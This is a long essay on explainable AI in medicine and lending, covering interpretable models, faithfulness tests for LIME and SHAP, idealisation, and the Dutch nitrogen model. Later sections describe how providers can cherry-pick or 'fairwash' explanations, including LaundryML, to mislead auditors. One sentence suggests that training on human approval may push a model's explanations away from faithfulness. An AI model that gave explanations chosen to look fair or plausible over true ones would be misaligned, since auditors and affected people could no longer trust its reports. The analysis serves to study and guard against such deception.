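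Step 4 goes too far. Doctors can sensibly use a test that is wrong 10% of the time if they know roughly when it fails. The philosopher Emily Sullivan objects to Rudin on the related ground that scientists also learn from models that are false in places. Users need a measure of how faithful a method is for a given task or group of similar cases, and Jacovi and Goldberg ask researchers to develop one. Rudin's caution is reasonable when no such measure is available.

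Step 5 matters most in practice, because if a readable model is just as good, nobody has to decide how much inaccuracy to tolerate in an explanation. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, but Rudin reports that three rules do about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. They also leave less room for clerical error. If people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain a mistake.

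Readable models can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they were able to correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect good readable models. When data is limited, many models usually fit it about equally well, and Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can read. Rudin presents this as a theory and adds that such models may be hard to find.

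Most of this evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts, such as age and past arrests. Images and text are harder. Rudin describes an image classifier that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts it has learned, such as the head of a particular bird species, and is about as accurate as the networks it was built from. But Jacovi and Goldberg collected results for language models that pick out a few words and decide from those alone. These models made between 0% and 199% more errors than similar models that use the whole text, depending on the method and the task.

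Any loss of accuracy from using a readable model therefore has to be measured for each task. One of Rudin's two policy proposals would help by requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of readable alternatives. The other, stricter proposal would forbid a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well.

Readable models need checking too. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. For example, attention mechanisms give each word in a text a weight, and researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on whether they were faithful to the model's reasoning.

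### Relying on tested performance

The philosopher Alex John London thinks that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine. *"Just" accuracy?* summarises his comparison of opaque models with ordinary medical practice, in which physicians can't always explain how or why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Good evidence that these drugs worked was enough for doctors to prescribe them.

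Convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials refuted the theory. On this view, a hospital that rejects a more accurate model because nobody can explain it accepts avoidable misdiagnoses. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, which defends readable models, reports the charge that preferring them may be a "lethal prejudice".

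Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that trust in an opaque algorithm should rest on evidence of its reliability that comes from outside the algorithm. Suppose a program P explains an opaque algorithm A by producing a heatmap. The heatmap may appeal to a doctor, but she still needs a reason to believe that it shows how A works. P may itself be opaque, and it may ignore variables that matter. If she needs a further explanation of P, the same question arises about that explanation.

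This argument shows that we can't tell whether an explanation is accurate from the explanation alone. An engineer can still check one by removing the scanner's contribution and seeing whether the alarm stops, but a doctor at the bedside usually can't.

In 2021, two groups of researchers criticized the use of explanations in medical AI. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports the argument by Boris Babic and colleagues that decisions still rest on the opaque model even after a second model has explained it. They called such explanations "fool's gold". Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues called them a "false hope" and recommended thorough validation instead. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites an experiment that seems to support these critics, in which explanation methods produced reassuring accounts of untrained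 models.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which Ghassemi also co-wrote with 48 others, makes a broader attack. It argues that explaining black boxes to win users' trust is paradoxical, and that attempts to reform the practice may make the confusion worse. It calls for qualified experts to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify its performance without claiming to explain its internals. It distinguishes trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which can rest on a good record alone. The paper still supports technical study of how models work and accepts that explanation tools help with debugging, so its main objection is to giving users these explanations as a reason for trust.

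### What average performance leaves out

A model with high average accuracy can still have a serious fault. Suppose a hospital finds that a model is 95% accurate. The hospital scans 90% of its patients on one machine, where the model is right 98% of the time, and the rest on another, where it is right only 68% of the time. Splitting the results by machine would reveal the problem, but the testers have to think of doing so. They are more likely to if they have a faithful explanation showing that the model relies on the scanner type.

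In a similar real case, which Rudin recounts, Zech and colleagues noticed that their neural network was picking up the word "portable" in X-ray images, which describes the equipment and not the patient. Although Rudin wants to stop explaining black boxes, she concedes that either a readable model or a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post-hoc explanations, concede that these can't reliably detect such faults.

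In another case, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment protected them. A test on past patients would have confirmed the model's accuracy. But if a hospital had used it to decide who could safely go home, it would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care. London's supporters can reply that nobody had tested the model for that use and that a clinical trial might well have exposed the danger, but the researchers found it by reading the model, before any patient was at risk.

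The comparison with drugs also has limits. Aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital, but Rudin notes that a model's accuracy can drop substantially when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment. A doctor also has to combine a model's output with what else she knows about the patient, which is hard if she can't tell what the model has already taken into account. Judges have the same difficulty with COMPAS. It ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

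Durán and Jongsma accept part of this view. They think reliability justifies believing a result but isn't enough to justify acting on it, so physicians still have to deliberate about what to do. Blackman reviewed both sides of the debate in 2025 and was persuaded by the case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not by the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

Patients may also be entitled to reasons for a decision, however accurate the model is. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fair procedure demands explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. A patient who doesn't get a transplant can ask why, and being told that the model is right 95% of the time doesn't answer the question. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers disputes about withdrawing treatment, which often arise because families don't know whether doctors think treatment is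 futile or are rationing it. It suggests that black-box models may be poorly suited to such decisions, though a more accurate prognosis might partly make up for this.

Hatherley and colleagues think that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. Human experts often can't describe how they really reached a judgement, and patients rely on them anyway. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* argues that the two cases differ because a patient can question a doctor and probe the parts of the decision that matter to her.

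Hatherley and colleagues also argue that post-hoc explanations can help clinicians justify their decisions, and they cite a study in which such explanations made radiologists more accurate. But they describe a case that counts against relying on justifications alone. A manager says he is rejecting a proposal because there is no money for it. The lack of money is real and a good reason to refuse, but his actual motive is that the change would affect his own role. He would still say no if money became available, so anyone who acted on the stated reason would waste their time, as would a patient who contested a decision after hearing the wrong reason for it.

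### How a true explanation can mislead

Requiring explanations to be faithful solves only part of the problem, because people infer more from an explanation than it states. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with language models that have two parts. The selector highlights some words, and the predictor gives an answer based on those words alone. Researchers have called the highlights faithful because the predictor sees nothing else.

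But the selector may in effect have already made the decision. In their example, a film review praises a movie about the history of Iran and is disappointed only that it is so short. The model wrongly classes the review as negative because it associates "Iran" with negative reviews, and changing the word to "Hawaii" would reverse the result. The selector has learned to highlight the kind of words people highlight, so it passes "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor did receive only that word, but a reader will still misunderstand why the model answered as it did.

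The selector could also signal the answer through the pattern of highlighting, for instance by marking words near the start for one answer and near the end for another. To test for this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a model's decision from the positions of the highlights alone. For one method on a set of film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For other combinations of method and dataset, it did barely better than chance. The 69% result shows that the positions carried information about the decision, but not that the predictor used it.

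Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to social attribution, meaning the human-like intentions that people read into behaviour. A reader may take highlighted words as a summary the model made before deciding, or as evidence it gathered afterwards. They call a faithful explanation "human-aligned" if the model behaves the way people take it to. They propose having the model decide from the full text, then select some words, and then check that it reaches the same decision from those words alone. This guarantees that the words support the decision, but not that they were the main reason for it, so a highlight could pass the check by showing "disappointed" while leaving out "Iran". Readers who don't know this limit may still mistake the highlighted words for the whole reason.

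Feng and Tan, in *Pragmatic AI Explanations*, use a mathematical model of conversation, the Rational Speech Act framework, to describe what listeners infer. It builds up from a listener who takes everything literally. For a sentence u and a possible state of the world w, with "∝" meaning "in proportion to":

- Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ [u is true in w] · P(w). She rules out every state in which the sentence is false and otherwise keeps her earlier beliefs, P(w).
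- Speaker: S₀(u | w) ∝ exp(α · ln L₀(w | u)). He prefers sentences that would make the literal listener more confident of the truth, and α is how strongly he prefers them.
- Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₀(u | w) · P(w). She asks in which state such a speaker would have been likely to say this.

In the pneumonia alarm example, suppose a doctor thinks it equally likely that only the shadow contributed to the score, only the scanner type did, or both did. The speaker can say "the shadow contributed", "the scanner type contributed" or "both contributed", and α is 1. If both contributed, he says "both contributed" half the time and each of the other sentences a quarter of the time. If only the shadow did, he always says "the shadow contributed". The table shows the doctor's beliefs after she hears that sentence.

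| What contributed | Before hearing it | If she takes it literally | If she reasons about the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow only | 33% | 50% | 80% |
| Scanner type only | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 33% | 50% | 20% |

Both the shadow and the scanner contributed, so the sentence is true. But the doctor ends up 80% sure that only the shadow contributed, because she reasonably assumes that a helpful speaker would have mentioned the scanner. In this example, a speaker who foresees this inference would say "both" 71% of the time instead of 50%.

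Feng and Tan argue that existing explanation methods resemble the simpler speaker, because they don't account for what listeners will infer about them. They admit that the framework is simplified, since it assumes that speaker and listener share a picture of the world, which may not be true of a person and an AI system. This also creates a problem for developers who train systems on explanations written by people, who write as if for a listener who believes another person is speaking. A listener who knows that the explanation comes from a machine may interpret the same words differently.

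## The view that some false explanations are legitimate simplifications

A speaker who leaves out the scanner misleads the doctor. But every explanation leaves something out, and many good scientific explanations contain statements that scientists know to be false. Some philosophers therefore count a falsehood as a legitimate simplification if it doesn't affect what the explanation's audience wants to know.

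### Idealisation in science

Philosophers of science call a deliberate distortion of this kind an idealisation. Their usual example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas to the amount of gas n (R is a constant). The law assumes that gas molecules don't interact. In fact they do, and physicists can put the interactions back by adding terms:

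PV = nRT(1 + B·n/V + C·(n/V)² + …)

B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. In a thin gas, n/V is small, so the extra terms are close to zero and the simple law is nearly right. In a dense gas, the extra terms are too large to ignore, so physicists use a different equation.

Carl Hempel insisted in 1965 that explanations must be true. *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories* (2025) reports that many later philosophers ask only for approximate truth, or for truth in the parts that matter. Michael Strevens thinks an idealisation should distort only what makes no difference to the result. On his view, setting the interactions between gas molecules to zero correctly conveys that they don't matter here. Catherine Elgin is more permissive and thinks even radical departures from the truth can be compatible with understanding. Doyle, Egan and colleagues note that both sides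 of this debate cite the ideal gas law.

Angela Potochnik also accepts distortions of factors that affect what is being explained. She argues that the world contains so many overlapping causes that scientists have to leave out some real ones to see the one they are studying. For example, vampire bats feed blood to hungry neighbours, and biologists explain this with a model in which the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Sexual reproduction affects how traits spread, but leaving it out makes it easier to see how sharing benefits a bat when other bats share in return. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026) cites Potochnik's claim that some idealisations are permanent, because scientists aren't trying to remove them.

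On Strevens's view, an explanation of the pneumonia alarm has to include the scanner, because the scanner made the difference to whether the alarm sounded. Potochnik would let a researcher who was interested only in how the model uses signs of disease leave the scanner out on purpose. The resulting explanation seems fine for the researcher's question, but it would be a bad answer to a doctor who asked why the alarm sounded.

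### The Dutch nitrogen model

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts the gas law with a simplification that failed. To reduce computation, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This shifted blame from roads to farms.

Suppose a nature reserve receives 60 units of nitrogen from farms and 40 from roads, and 30 of those 40 come from roads more than 5 km away. With the cut-off, the model counts only 10 units from roads, so the farms' share rises from 60% to 86%.

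According to RIVM (2021), the Dutch public health institute, the 5 km limit applied to road traffic in permit calculations, while farming and industry had no limit. Sullivan dates the model to 2021, but an advisory committee had criticised this imbalance in 2020. Pig Business' *Commissie-Hordijk*, an article in the farming trade press, reports that the committee thought that if any source were to have a limit, it should be farms. Ammonia from farms tends to land closer to its source than nitrogen oxides, the main form of nitrogen in exhaust fumes. The committee preferred to treat all sources alike, and in July 2021 the government began to introduce a 25 km limit for all of them.

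*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes a test from Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober that separates the two cases. They call an idealisation harmless if correcting it wouldn't change the prediction much. The gas law passes this test for a thin gas, but the 5 km limit fails it for the nature reserve. The limit might pass if the question were how much pollution reaches houses beside a motorway.

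A Dutch court also asked whether the 5 km limit suited its use. Valkering's (2026) note on the case, *Noot bij ABRvS 5 april 2023*, lists the court's objections to a decision about a road, including that the decision didn't adequately explain how calculations with this limit could support complete and definitive conclusions about protected nature areas. The court expected the people who had simplified to justify doing so, which seems a sensible rule for explanations of AI systems too.

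### Fleisher's defence of LIME

The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that LIME produces idealised models much like those in science, except that they are models of another model. He was answering critics, such as Babic and colleagues, who say that post-hoc explanations are mere rationalisations, or stories made up after the fact. Fleisher reconstructs their argument roughly like this:

1. The explanation works differently from the black box.
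2. It doesn't always give the same output as the black box.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't give people much understanding.
4. So post-hoc explanations probably don't give people much understanding.

Fleisher accepts steps 1 and 2 but rejects step 3, because people learn from the gas law and the bat model even though each has both faults. He also argues that LIME's distortions have the benefits of scientific idealisations. LIME's weighted sum is simple enough to follow, and greying out parts of a picture marks them as unimportant. LIME also concentrates on small changes to the case at hand, which are the easiest for people to make. A loan applicant, for example, learns more from the effect of a slightly higher income than from that of an enormous one.

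This is a good reply to step 3, but as Fleisher acknowledges, it doesn't show that any particular LIME explanation is accurate enough. Anyone can make a simple model that is false, so he thinks we should trust explanations for the same kinds of reasons we trust scientific models, such as accurate predictions. He admits that well-supported explanations may be rare at present, partly because different methods often disagree. He also requires that when a bank owes an applicant a justification, the reason it gives is true, so if it cites low income, low income must actually have led to the refusal.

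The comparison with simplifications in physics is weakest on whether readers can tell what was simplified. A physicist who reads that molecules don't interact knows that this is false, and infers that the interactions don't matter. A doctor who sees half an X-ray greyed out can't infer that this half didn't matter, because the model may have ignored it, used it slightly, or used it in a way that a weighted sum can't represent.

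There is some evidence that people learn from these explanations anyway. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which post-hoc explanations made users better at predicting how changes to a model's input would affect its output.

### Sullivan's four stages

Sullivan thinks Fleisher has shown at most that LIME aims at a legitimate kind of idealisation. SIDEs ("Separating Idealization from Deceptive 'Explanations'") is a procedure for checking whether a method succeeds at this. Like Tekkesinoglu, Sullivan calls explanations that fail "deceptive" whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

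Researchers first state what the explanation is for and what people need to know about the model for that purpose. LIME was designed to establish trust, but Sullivan points out that trust can mean different things. Patients often trust a diagnosis they don't understand, while other people trust a decision only once they understand the reasons for it. A simplification that suits the patients could therefore be inadequate for the others.

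The next element is the idealisation practice, which is the kind of distortion the method uses and the justification for using it. Sullivan assumes for the sake of argument that explanation methods follow Strevens's approach, because their developers usually say they want to find the inputs that made the difference.

Researchers then have to turn the ideal behind that practice into a testable rule. Strevens's ideal is to find the smallest set of factors that made the difference and distort only the rest. Sullivan suggests three candidate rules, in which b is the black box, e is the explanation model, X is the full set of inputs, and I_e is the set of inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

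- Map: b(x) = e(x) for every x. The explanation model gives the same output as the black box for all inputs.
- Elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X) for every Y ⊂ I_e. Removing any of the supposedly irrelevant inputs, alone or together, leaves the decision unchanged.
- Prob: P(rule(x)) > t for every x. One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t.

The last stage is the explanation that users see. Researchers check whether users understand its purpose and its limits.

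### Applying the rules to the pneumonia alarm

In the pneumonia example, the scanner type adds 0.5 to the score, the shadow adds 0.2 and fever adds 0.1. The alarm sounds when the score is above 0.45. The table shows elimination applied to the two explanations.

| Explanation | What the test removes | Remaining score | Does the alarm still sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The shadow raised the alarm" | Scanner type | 0.3 | No |
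| | Fever | 0.7 | Yes |
| | Both | 0.2 | No |
| "The scanner type raised the alarm" | Shadow | 0.6 | Yes |
| | Fever | 0.7 | Yes |
| | Both | 0.5 | Yes |

The shadow explanation fails because the alarm stops when the scanner's contribution is removed. The scanner explanation passes every time. An explanation that listed all three inputs would also pass, since it leaves nothing to remove, but the three together aren't the smallest set that is enough to trigger the alarm.

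Map can give a different result when people apply it loosely. This model sounds the alarm for exactly those patients who were on the faulty type of scanner, since a shadow and fever add up to only 0.3. Suppose the hospital usually sends its sickest patients to that scanner, so that 90 out of 100 patients either were on it and have a shadow, or were not and have none. A rule that sounds the alarm whenever there is a shadow then agrees with the model for 90% of patients. If t is 0.8 and we measure the probability across patients, the shadow explanation passes the probabilistic version of map, even though it fails elimination for every alarm it is supposed to explain.

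ProPublica's model of COMPAS may have had the same problem. Sullivan recognises this problem and suggests that an explanation method may need to satisfy both map and elimination. She thinks a probabilistic rule could suit developers looking for bugs, but not users who want the actual reason for a decision.

### Sullivan's verdict on current methods

LIME and SHAP fail the strict version of map. In the tests Sullivan cites, the best feature-attribution method agreed with the black box almost 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Whether they pass the probabilistic version depends on the threshold, but Sullivan thinks even a threshold of 0.8 may be too low to show what caused a decision.

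Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly. She inferred that LIME and SHAP don't reliably satisfy it, partly because researchers have hidden a model's most important input from both methods. But those researchers set out to fool the methods, so their results show that elimination can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. Sullivan's conclusion that failure is widespread is plausible, but it is based more on argument than on measurement.

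Defenders of counterfactual explanations say they can't be false, because they come from running the black box itself. Sullivan replies that somebody still has to choose which counterfactuals to show, and that the right choice depends on the purpose. If the purpose is to tell people how to get a better result, the explanation should name things they can change. It would then leave out race or sex, even if that was the biggest reason for the decision. Sullivan accepts this omission as long as users know that they are getting advice and not the main reason for the decision.

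Useful advice also has to be right about the world. Suppose a model rejects a patient for an operation, and she is told that she would have qualified if she had weighed 10 kg less and everything else had stayed the same. If she loses the weight, her blood pressure will probably change too, so the model may still reject her. To avoid this, developers need to know how the inputs affect one another outside the model. Sullivan cites a review that found most methods for giving such advice don't try to represent these effects. She thinks one method that works with imperfect causal knowledge may do better.

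### Simplifications that only experts recognise

The gas law succeeds partly because the people who use it know enough physics to see where it is false. Many people who receive explanations of AI systems lack comparable knowledge, so an explanation can pass a technical test and still mislead them.

An engineer who knows about the elimination test, for example, will take the scanner explanation to mean that the scanner type was enough to trigger the alarm without the other inputs. A doctor may take it to mean that the model ignored the shadow and the fever, or even that there was no sign of pneumonia. But the shadow and fever added 0.3 to the score, and they are reasons to suspect pneumonia whatever the model does. Adding "the shadow and fever also counted, but they would not have been enough" would prevent these misreadings. Sullivan suggests user studies that ask people what they think an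 explanation is for and where its limits are. Such studies would show whether the extra sentence is necessary.

### Who decides the purpose

SIDEs raises the question of what purpose an explanation should have, but doesn't say who decides when people disagree. The Dutch nitrogen dispute shows why this matters. In an exchange published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the minister was asked whether the new distance limit was mainly meant to make infrastructure permits easier to grant. The minister denied it and said the limit was a response to the committee's findings. If the purpose had been to make permits easier to grant, a limit that left out a lot of pollution might have counted as a success.

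Pragmatists have the same difficulty, but Sullivan's approach has an advantage. Once people agree that the purpose is to learn why the alarm sounded, the shadow explanation fails elimination however much doctors like it. A seller could still argue for a weaker rule or a lower threshold, so the choice of rule and threshold also needs justification.

### What it means to remove an input

Elimination is easy to apply to a sum because we can delete a number, but a neural network needs something in place of the missing input. For an X-ray, that could be a grey patch, an average patch, or a patch from another patient's scan. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to unstated choices like this one. Some replacements produce images unlike anything the model saw in training, so the test measures how the model responds to unfamiliar images.

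The choice of replacement can change whether an explanation of the pneumonia alarm passes elimination. Suppose half of all patients are on the faulty type of scanner and half have a fever, so the scanner contributes 0.25 on average and fever contributes 0.05. If "removing" an input means replacing its contribution with the average, the score without the scanner is 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.55, and the alarm still sounds. With both the scanner and the fever replaced, the score is 0.5, which is still enough to sound the alarm, so the shadow explanation now passes. A claim that an explanation passed elimination therefore means little unless we also know what replaced the missing inputs.

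Elimination may also allow several explanations. In a model where the shadow and the scanner type each add 0.5, either one is enough to trigger the alarm. Both explanations pass, so a seller could truthfully mention only the shadow. Testers could prevent this by reporting every smallest set of inputs that passes.

Interactions between inputs make the test harder to run. If a shadow and fever trigger an alarm only in combination, elimination correctly shows that the explanation must mention both, but not that they work together. Because inputs can matter in combination even when none matters alone, testers have to try every combination of the supposedly irrelevant ones. With 20 such inputs, there are more than a million combinations. An X-ray divided into hundreds of patches has far too many to test, so testers would have to sample them and accept a probable result instead of a certain one.

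In some models, almost every input may affect how the others work. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many of the best scientific models can't be split into accurate parts that matter and distorted parts that don't. If a neural network is like this, an explanation that passes elimination may have to list nearly everything, so it wouldn't simplify much.

### Using several explanations together

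Sullivan's main suggestion for methods that fail is to use several of them at once. Chemists similarly use two models of chemical bonds with incompatible assumptions, because each captures something the other misses. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals might complement each other in the same way when used to explain a black box. Using several methods could also make manipulation harder, since attacks designed to fool LIME didn't work against SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME.

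Sullivan admits that nobody has a good rule for combining explanations that conflict, and that showing users several can confuse them. She therefore thinks the approach may be useful only to engineers who audit models. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) is stricter and counts an explanation as robust only if different methods with the same goal agree on it. It cites research in which LIME and SHAP rarely agreed. Agreement would be some evidence that a result doesn't come from the quirks of one method, but it wouldn't be proof, because two methods can make the same mistake if, for example, they both replace missing inputs with averages.

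### What a faithful simplification says about the world

An explanation that follows all of Sullivan's rules still describes only the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that scientists often treat such an explanation as an account of the world. A reliability test compares the model's predictions with real outcomes, and a faithfulness test compares the explanation with the model. For a model that predicts a disease, neither test compares how the model works with how the disease works. Oh and Jin conclude that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model wouldn't show what causes the disease.

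For example, Caruana and colleagues studied a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. A faithful explanation of the model would include that pattern, even though asthma doesn't protect people from pneumonia. Oh and Jin think such explanations can suggest hypotheses, as long as researchers check them against independent theory or evidence.

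## How fitting an explanation to its audience can separate it from the model

A developer who mainly wanted doctors to like the explanations could have changed only the explanation of Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, so that asthma appeared as a risk. Doctors would have found that more sensible, but the model would have kept rating asthma patients as low-risk.

Páez expects designers to balance faithfulness to the model against users' needs, while Herman predicted that users' needs would take priority. For feature attributions and counterfactuals, whether an explanation stays faithful depends on how developers fit it to its audience. They can produce several explanations and show the one that suits the audience, or build the audience's expectations into the explanation method.

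### Choosing among explanations that disagree

Developers can usually choose among several explanations, because different methods often explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and interviewed 25 data scientists about it, 21 of whom had often run into it. The interviewees minded when methods disagreed about which inputs mattered most, in what order, or in which direction, but not when methods gave an input different scores, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

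Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures of how much two methods agree. The simplest is the share of the k most important inputs that the methods have in common, so two methods that share three of their top five inputs score 0.6. Stricter versions also require the same rank or the same direction. They then compared six methods on several models. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. In one test on photographs, LIME and a common version of SHAP shared 95% of their top image regions. But two other methods, which score single pixels, ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders.

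Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. The most common reason for a choice (33%) was that one method had better theory behind it or was newer, followed by one explanation matching the participant's intuition better (32%). Fourteen participants said they encountered explanations that disagreed in their own work, but only two of them proposed to resolve the disagreement by measuring how accurately each explanation reflected the model.

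This is a small study, but it shows how fitting can happen without any wish to deceive. Someone who picks whichever explanation matches her intuition is selecting for plausibility, which doesn't necessarily make her choice less faithful. There may be no uniquely correct way to divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs, and if two explanations are equally faithful, she loses no faithfulness by choosing the more intuitive one. But narrower questions have definite answers, such as whether the pneumonia alarm would stop without the scanner's contribution, and intuition is an unreliable way to answer them.

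### Explanations chosen to suit the provider

The person who chooses an explanation may not be the person who needs it. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, describes three ways a company can get the explanation it wants without changing the model or its data. The company can switch to another explanation method, change the settings of its current one, or, if the method involves chance, rerun it until it produces a suitable explanation.

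In one example, a credit model refused an applicant, and ten algorithms searched for a counterfactual, a version of the applicant that the model would have accepted. Nine found one. Two of them changed a single fact about the applicant, each a different one, and another changed all 14. The company could truthfully give any of the nine as an explanation. One popular algorithm also lets the company list the inputs that an explanation may mention. If the company leaves sex and race off the list, the explanations will never reveal discrimination.

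Goethals and colleagues also give medical examples. After a failed operation, a hospital or device manufacturer could choose the explanation that draws attention away from its own mistake. When an AI system recommends treatments, a clinic could favour explanations that support expensive ones, and an insurer those that support cheap ones. These scenarios are hypothetical, so they show what could happen but not how often it does.

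In another of their scenarios, a lender advises the applicants it favors to request a slightly smaller loan, and advises the others to raise their incomes by a large amount. All of this advice can be true of the model. The lender discriminates by choosing who gets the useful advice, so a test that checks the faithfulness of one explanation at a time would miss the discrimination.

*Explanation Hacking* (2024) argues that recourse explanations, which tell people what they could feasibly do to get a different decision, can lead to "explanation hacking", and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. The term recalls p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until a result looks significant. Similarly, a bank could search through the changes that would have secured a loan until it found one that suited the bank, such as opening a savings account there. Following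 this advice might get the applicant a loan, but the advice might have little to do with why the bank refused her.

Having many explanations to choose from can be useful, depending on whether the setting is cooperative or adversarial, a distinction Goethals and colleagues take from Sebastian Bordt and colleagues. When engineers debug their own company's model, they want the same thing as whoever supplies the explanations, so a wide choice helps them. The setting is adversarial when a rejected loan applicant suspects discrimination, and she can't count on the bank to choose an explanation that serves her interests.

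### Fairwashing

A company can also search for a flattering explanation automatically. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for giving people the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They imagine a company that fears an audit and wants a simple, fair-looking model to show in place of its unfair black box. Their program, LaundryML, looks for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

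(1 − β) · misfit + β · unfairness + λK

Misfit is the share of cases in which the rules and the black box disagree. Unfairness is the gap between the rates at which the rules give two groups favourable decisions. K is the number of rules, and β and λ are weights. The program produces many lists of rules, and the company picks the most convenient one. On real data about incomes and reoffending, Aïvodji and colleagues found lists that imitated the black box closely but were considerably less unfair than the black box.

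An invented example shows why this is possible. A bank's model approves 35 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women, a gap of 30 percentage points. Suppose an explanation model differs only in refusing 5 of the approved men and approving 5 of the refused women. It agrees with the bank's model in 90% of cases, but its gap is only 10 points. If it instead refuses 8 of the approved men and approves 7 of the refused women, it still agrees in 85% of cases, and the gap disappears. Each changed answer adds 0.01 to the misfit and subtracts 0.02 from the unfairness, so, apart from any effect on the number of rules, the changes improve the overall score when β is above 1/3.

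The best feature-attribution method in the tests Sullivan cites did no better than that, so an auditor who sees only a fidelity score of 85% can't tell an honest approximation from a fairwashed one. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that a fairwashed explanation can also fit later decisions that the company didn't use to build it, and they expect detection to be difficult. They propose measuring the risk by calculating how much unfairness varies among all high-fidelity explanations. In the bank example, an explanation model with 85% agreement could show any gap from 0 to 60 points, which would warn the auditor that the fidelity score is little evidence of fairness.

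### Building expectations into the method

LaundryML penalises an explanation for showing something unwelcome. Herman's formula similarly penalises an explanation for differing from what users expect. In the pneumonia example, this penalty changed the ranking of two inputs, but it can also reverse the stated direction of an effect.

Suppose a dosing model lowers its recommendation by 1 unit whenever some input rises by 1, so the true coefficient is −1. Experts expect a coefficient of +1. The explanation method reports the coefficient a that minimises

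(a + 1)² + λ(a − 1)²

Here λ is the weight on the experts' expectations, like Herman's C, but λ can be larger than 1. Setting the derivative, 2(a + 1) + 2λ(a − 1), to zero gives a = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1).

| Weight on expectations, λ | Reported effect, a | Misfit to the model, (a + 1)² | Distance from expectations, (a − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | +0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
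| 9 | +0.8 | 3.24 | 0.04 |

At λ = 1, the explanation reports that the input has no effect. At λ = 3, it reports an effect in the wrong direction. The model is the same in every row, and experts who graded the explanations by their own knowledge would give the best marks to the last row, which fits the model worst. (Training a language model on human approval may put similar pressure on its explanations.)

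### The insulin study

He, Ying and colleagues (2026) used penalties of this kind in a real medical system in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (titration means adjusting a dose step by step). Their neural network recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and its average error was about 1 unit on records from 1,275 patients at one hospital and 292 at two others.

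To explain a recommendation, they started with a relative of SHAP that scores pairs of inputs as well as single ones. Like LIME, it fits the scores to the network's outputs on altered copies of the patient's record. He and colleagues then added penalties for breaking medical rules, so that the method minimises

Σ wₘ · misfitₘ + Σ λₖ · constraintₖ

In this formula, misfitₘ is the error on altered copy m, wₘ is that copy's weight, constraintₖ measures how badly the scores break medical rule k, and λₖ is that rule's weight. The rules came from guidelines and established clinical knowledge. One rule discourages explanations in which a fall in blood sugar raises the insulin dose, and another stops explanations from placing too much emphasis on missing records. Three specialists reviewed the explanations and engineers adjusted the penalties, repeating this until the specialists agreed that the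 explanations made medical sense.

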